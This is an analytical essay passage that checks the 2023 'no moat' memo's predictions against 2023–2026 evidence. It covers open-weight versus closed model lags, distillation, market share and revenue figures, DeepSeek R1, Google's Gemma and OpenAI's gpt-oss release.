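In their August 2023 paper "Open (For Business)", David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accepted that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argued that a few companies would still control the computing power, the data and the main routes to customers. Openness can even strengthen those companies. Meta's PyTorch, for example, encourages outsiders to build things that work well with Meta's own systems.

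Tse and colleagues take a more favourable view. Their framework comes from the research group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. They argue that open weights make it easier for new firms to enter the market and for poorer countries to adapt AI to their needs, though they acknowledge that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power. The two positions are largely compatible. A hospital can run Llama on its own servers without relying on OpenAI for its daily work, but it still needs Meta or another rich developer to produce a better model next year.

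### What carries over from Linux

Linux and Llama have both relied on rich companies, but many companies, including IBM, pay for the same Linux, while Meta alone paid for Llama. Hosting is more similar. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft made the weights available through their clouds. A dissatisfied customer can move to another host and keep the same model, much as a Linux user can.

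Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also partly makes up for the difficulty of merging. A LoRA can't be moved to a new base model, but a developer can sometimes transfer the skill it added by running the old model on many questions, saving the answers and training the new model on them.

Access to the old model's weights helps because the developer can also see the probability it gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 90% to Canberra and 8% to Sydney, which contains more information than the word "Canberra" alone. Sernau recommended distillation when a better design made the old weights unusable.

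Meta used distillation to help make its small Llama 3.2 models in 2024. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Meta发布新蒸馏版模型 扎克伯格谈开源竞争* that Muse Glimmer is a distilled version of Muse Spark 1.2. Outsiders have improved Llama through distillation too. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek released Llama models that it had trained on the output of its own reasoning model. Distillation still needs a stronger model, and the low-cost imitation that Gudibande and colleagues tested passed on style much better than knowledge.

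The owners of closed models may also try to prevent others from distilling them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American companies' models. Zuckerberg defended the practice in an August 2026 essay on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Meta was trailing its closed rivals by then, so it probably had more to gain from this principle than they did.

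### Whether Meta was the "one clear winner"

Sernau expected Meta to win because it could put the whole world's free work straight into its products. Meta did get useful software, such as llama.cpp, and many developers learned to work with its models. But it could not simply merge their fine-tuned versions into the next Llama, and it had to pay for each new base model itself. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Meta formed an expensive new research team in 2025 to get back into the AI race. Its need for that team suggests that free labour had not kept it ahead.

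Chan wrote that by August 2026 Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not taken its open approach. Selling access to closed models had brought these rivals billions of dollars, according to 凤凰网's *6500字“檄文”杀入AI圈，万亿科技巨头要改游戏规则* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Meta's spending on AI infrastructure had cut its free cash flow, the money left after investment, by 91%.

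That fall is weak evidence against open models, because closed ones need data centres too. Meta also never planned to make its money by selling Llama, and nobody knows how the company would have done if it had kept Llama closed. But Sernau predicted that Meta would beat its competitors, and by 2026 it was behind the three that had kept their best models closed.

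## How the memo's predictions fared from 2023 to 2026

Besides the failed prediction about Meta, Sernau made four others, about paying customers, small models, Google and OpenAI. Whether they came true depends partly on how good open-weight models have become.

### How far open-weight models lag

The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323.

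Raschka converts these scores into a lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the open model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's 337 points on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days at release. Nobody released a better open-weight model after that, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Ergo's lag was 177 days.

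Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the test. It later combined many tests into one index and found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI measured the lag, since the later estimate also covers the period of the earlier one. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months.

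Open models may lag closed ones by more than four months. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on doing well on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

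The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in finding and exploiting security flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had previously measured a lag of four to seven months with a slightly older model, and its measurement before that was six to ten months.

It is hard to say whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. In Raschka's comparison, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, and two leading models of 2026, Kimi K3 and Ergo, were 95 and 175 days behind. Writing for SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles. It widens when a closed company finds a new way to make models useful, then narrows as others work out how it was done. They found that in each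 cycle, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. The overall lag could still be steady, because closed companies have usually released something better by the time open models catch up.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fits a straight line to the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one index, and the line reaches zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't fully believe this projection because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

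### DeepSeek and the 24-hour claim

DeepSeek's R1 did more for the memo's reputation than any other release. The Chinese company published it with open weights on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model 130 days earlier with a preview of o1. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value (Nicolas 2026, *The moat is moot*), the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

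Two weeks later Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, defended the memo in *We Have No Moat* (2025). He wrote that open models had once needed months to match closed ones, but that the closed companies' advantage had "shrunk to 24 hours". His evidence was that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had released an open version of OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, a day after the original.

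Zemlin himself called the copy "not yet comparable". Deep Research combines a language model with software that lets it search and plan, and Hugging Face had copied only the software. It got its best results by running that software on o1, OpenAI's closed model. The episode therefore supports the narrower claim that outsiders can quickly copy the software around a model, an area where llama.cpp had already shown how well open development works. Every open-weight release for which Raschka gives a lag came out at least 64 days behind.

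*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up with closed models. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think two Chinese models from 2026, Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

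### Large models and small ones

Sernau expected small models to overtake large ones because developers could improve them cheaply. Open-weight models instead came closer to the frontier mainly by becoming large. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same size as the model behind Vicuna. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 36 times as many, for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

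Moonshot still trained its model with much less computation than its American rivals use. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, yet the two have similar scores (150.0 and 148.2). A company can nearly match a leading model with a fraction of the computation if it is willing to do so several months later. That helps explain why the lag has stayed short, but even that fraction costs far more than Sernau's $100.

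Small models have improved quickly too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. But large models also improved over that year, so the small ones have not yet overtaken them.

### Who pays for closed models

People and companies pay a lot for closed models. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to the prospectus figures that Nicolas cites. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Google's revenue from its Gemini models is harder to isolate because they also support its search and cloud businesses.

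User numbers are weaker evidence of willingness to pay. In October 2025 more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 650 million used Google's Gemini app each month, but most of them paid nothing. Sernau did not allow for closed models being free. A free open model has no price advantage over a free closed one, and it is less convenient for anyone who would have to install it.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, provides a better test because its customers pay for every token and can choose any model. For most of 2025, its data went against Sernau's prediction that customers would not pay for restricted models when comparable open ones were available. Tunguz (2025), an investor, reported that open models' share of use had stayed at 22–25%, apart from a brief rise, although they were 10 to 100 times cheaper. Mert Demirer and colleagues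 also found that open models were far cheaper than closed ones of similar ability but had less than a third of the market. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue calculated that closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and were six times as expensive on average as open ones, and that many customers could have switched to an open model that was both cheaper and better.

In 2026 the volume moved to open models, but much less of the spending did. The table shows figures from OpenRouter, as Nicolas gives them, and from a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The June and July figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, and the August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). OpenRouter's spending share for January is calculated from the average prices.

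| Service and month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January | 32% | about 10% |
| OpenRouter, October | 70% | 28% |
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% |

Heise online (2026) reported that by October open-weight models had passed 70% of tokens on Vercel as well. Most of this growth went to Chinese companies. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

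The customers of these services are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably choose open models more often than other buyers do. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) notes that the OpenRouter data also leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from the AI companies. Large companies have been slower to change. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that business customers of the data company Databricks raised the open-weight share of their tokens from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. These figures cover only the models that Databricks hosts.

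Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, help explain why tokens and money have divided in this way. They compared models on their accuracy on a test of difficult science questions and the cost of running the whole test. This is fairer than comparing prices per token, since a reasoning model may use many more tokens to reach an answer. They picked out the models that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy. In November 2025, most of the cheap and medium-priced models in this group were open-weight, while the most accurate were mostly closed.

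Buyers with easy tasks have good reason to choose an open model, but those who need the fewest errors often have to pay for a closed one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the newest leading models rose at least threefold. Companies that sell closed models can lose the work they were paid for last year to cheap open models and still earn more from customers who want the latest.

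*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions. Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 at a cost of $20.68, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 for $3.73. The closed model cost 5.5 times as much for a score 14% higher. A hospital could easily justify the extra $16.95 if it meant better treatment, but paying 5.5 times as much would matter to a company that sorts millions of routine emails. All nine models failed on 42% of the decisions, so neither model should make them alone.

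Sernau's claim about payment was more accurate than it appears from the revenue figures. Customers did move routine work to open models once those were good enough. But he expected open models to reach comparable quality at every level, and they haven't done so at the top of the market.

### Google's recovery and Gemma

Google needed to catch up with OpenAI in quality. It was not behind open models, as Sernau himself admitted in 2023. Google launched the closed Gemini models that December, and Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. OpenAI narrowly passed it in December, but Google regained the lead in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6 points. Anthropic's best model scored 155.3, a difference well within the margin of error, and the best open-weight model scored 148.2.

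Google's next large models were delayed that summer, and the company released Gemini 4 in the autumn. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked one version, Gemini 4 Neon, third overall in November, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of every open-weight model. EconoTimes lists Neon's starting price as $3 per million input tokens, more than twice what hosts charged for Muse Spark Open.

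Google has had more trouble at the cheap end of the market, where Sernau's warning about speed and cost was most relevant. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the tokens on Vercel's service in April 2026 but overtook Google there in July. The change was greatest among personal assistants. Vercel reported that Google's share of that work fell by more than half in a month, and that most of the tokens Google lost across the service went to DeepSeek.

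The memo recommended publishing the weights of small versions of Google's language models, and Google did this with Gemma. The first Gemma models, from February 2024, had 2 and 7 billion parameters and used the same technology as Gemini. The largest version of Gemma 4, from April 2026, has 31 billion. Google has kept the main Gemini models closed, so it followed Sernau's suggestion without accepting the memo's claim that its best technology was no longer worth protecting.

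He had also hoped that Google would lead the open-source community. Google has a place in it through Gemma but does not lead it. Databricks' charts of open-weight use show Z.AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot separately and group everyone else, including Google, under "other".

### OpenAI's open-weight release

Sernau wrote that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI "unless they change their stance". In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company might need a different open-source strategy. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and allowed anyone to use them commercially.

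Two days after releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5 and kept its weights private. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 150.0 points and gpt-oss-120b 140.8. GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5, scores almost the same as gpt-oss-120b.

Releasing gpt-oss changed OpenAI's product range more than its stance. If Sernau would have accepted the release as enough, his prediction no longer applies to OpenAI and nobody can test it. If he meant that OpenAI had to open its best models, OpenAI did not do so, and open alternatives still have not eclipsed it. Either way, gpt-oss does not explain OpenAI's survival, because OpenAI's customers were paying for the closed models.

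### "The moat is moot"

In an essay published on 3 December 2026, Nicolas accepts much of the memo's argument but rejects its conclusion. Nicolas agrees that individual models are becoming interchangeable and that their price is falling towards zero, then gives two arguments that the leading companies can still earn money.

The first is an analogy with email, HTTP (the rules by which browsers request web pages) and SMS, which are open to everyone even though a few companies dominate the industries that rely on them. That is true, and it shows that free technology doesn't rule out large profits. But these companies profit from their hold on customers. Changing an email address is a nuisance because everyone has the old one, and advertisers go to Google because people search there. The people who designed email and HTTP earned very little from them. By this analogy, the money in AI could go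 to the makers of popular applications and leave the companies that train models with nothing.

Customers also change models far more easily than email addresses. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's service have a half-life of only six weeks. People may stay with ChatGPT out of habit, as they do with Gmail, but developers who buy tokens have little reason to be loyal.

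Nicolas's second argument, which does not depend on customer loyalty, is that by the time a rival matches a company's model, the company is selling a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks, and open models take about twice as long to catch up. As evidence, Nicolas points out that tokens from closed models on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much as those from open models in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

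That ratio compares average prices, so it can rise simply because people give more bulk work to very cheap open models. It does not show that anyone pays six times as much for the same task. In the same data, closed models' share of spending fell from about 90% to 72% over those months. Their revenue on OpenRouter still grew, because total spending there rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together raised their share of all corporate AI spending from 67% to 86% in a year, so closed models' loss of share on OpenRouter may not be typical.

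Staying ahead is also expensive. Nicolas cites Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. It is between 65% and 85%, depending on which costs count as direct. Gross margin normally leaves out the cost of developing the next model. If a lead lasts three or four months, Anthropic has to keep paying that cost for as long as it wants to charge more than Moonshot.
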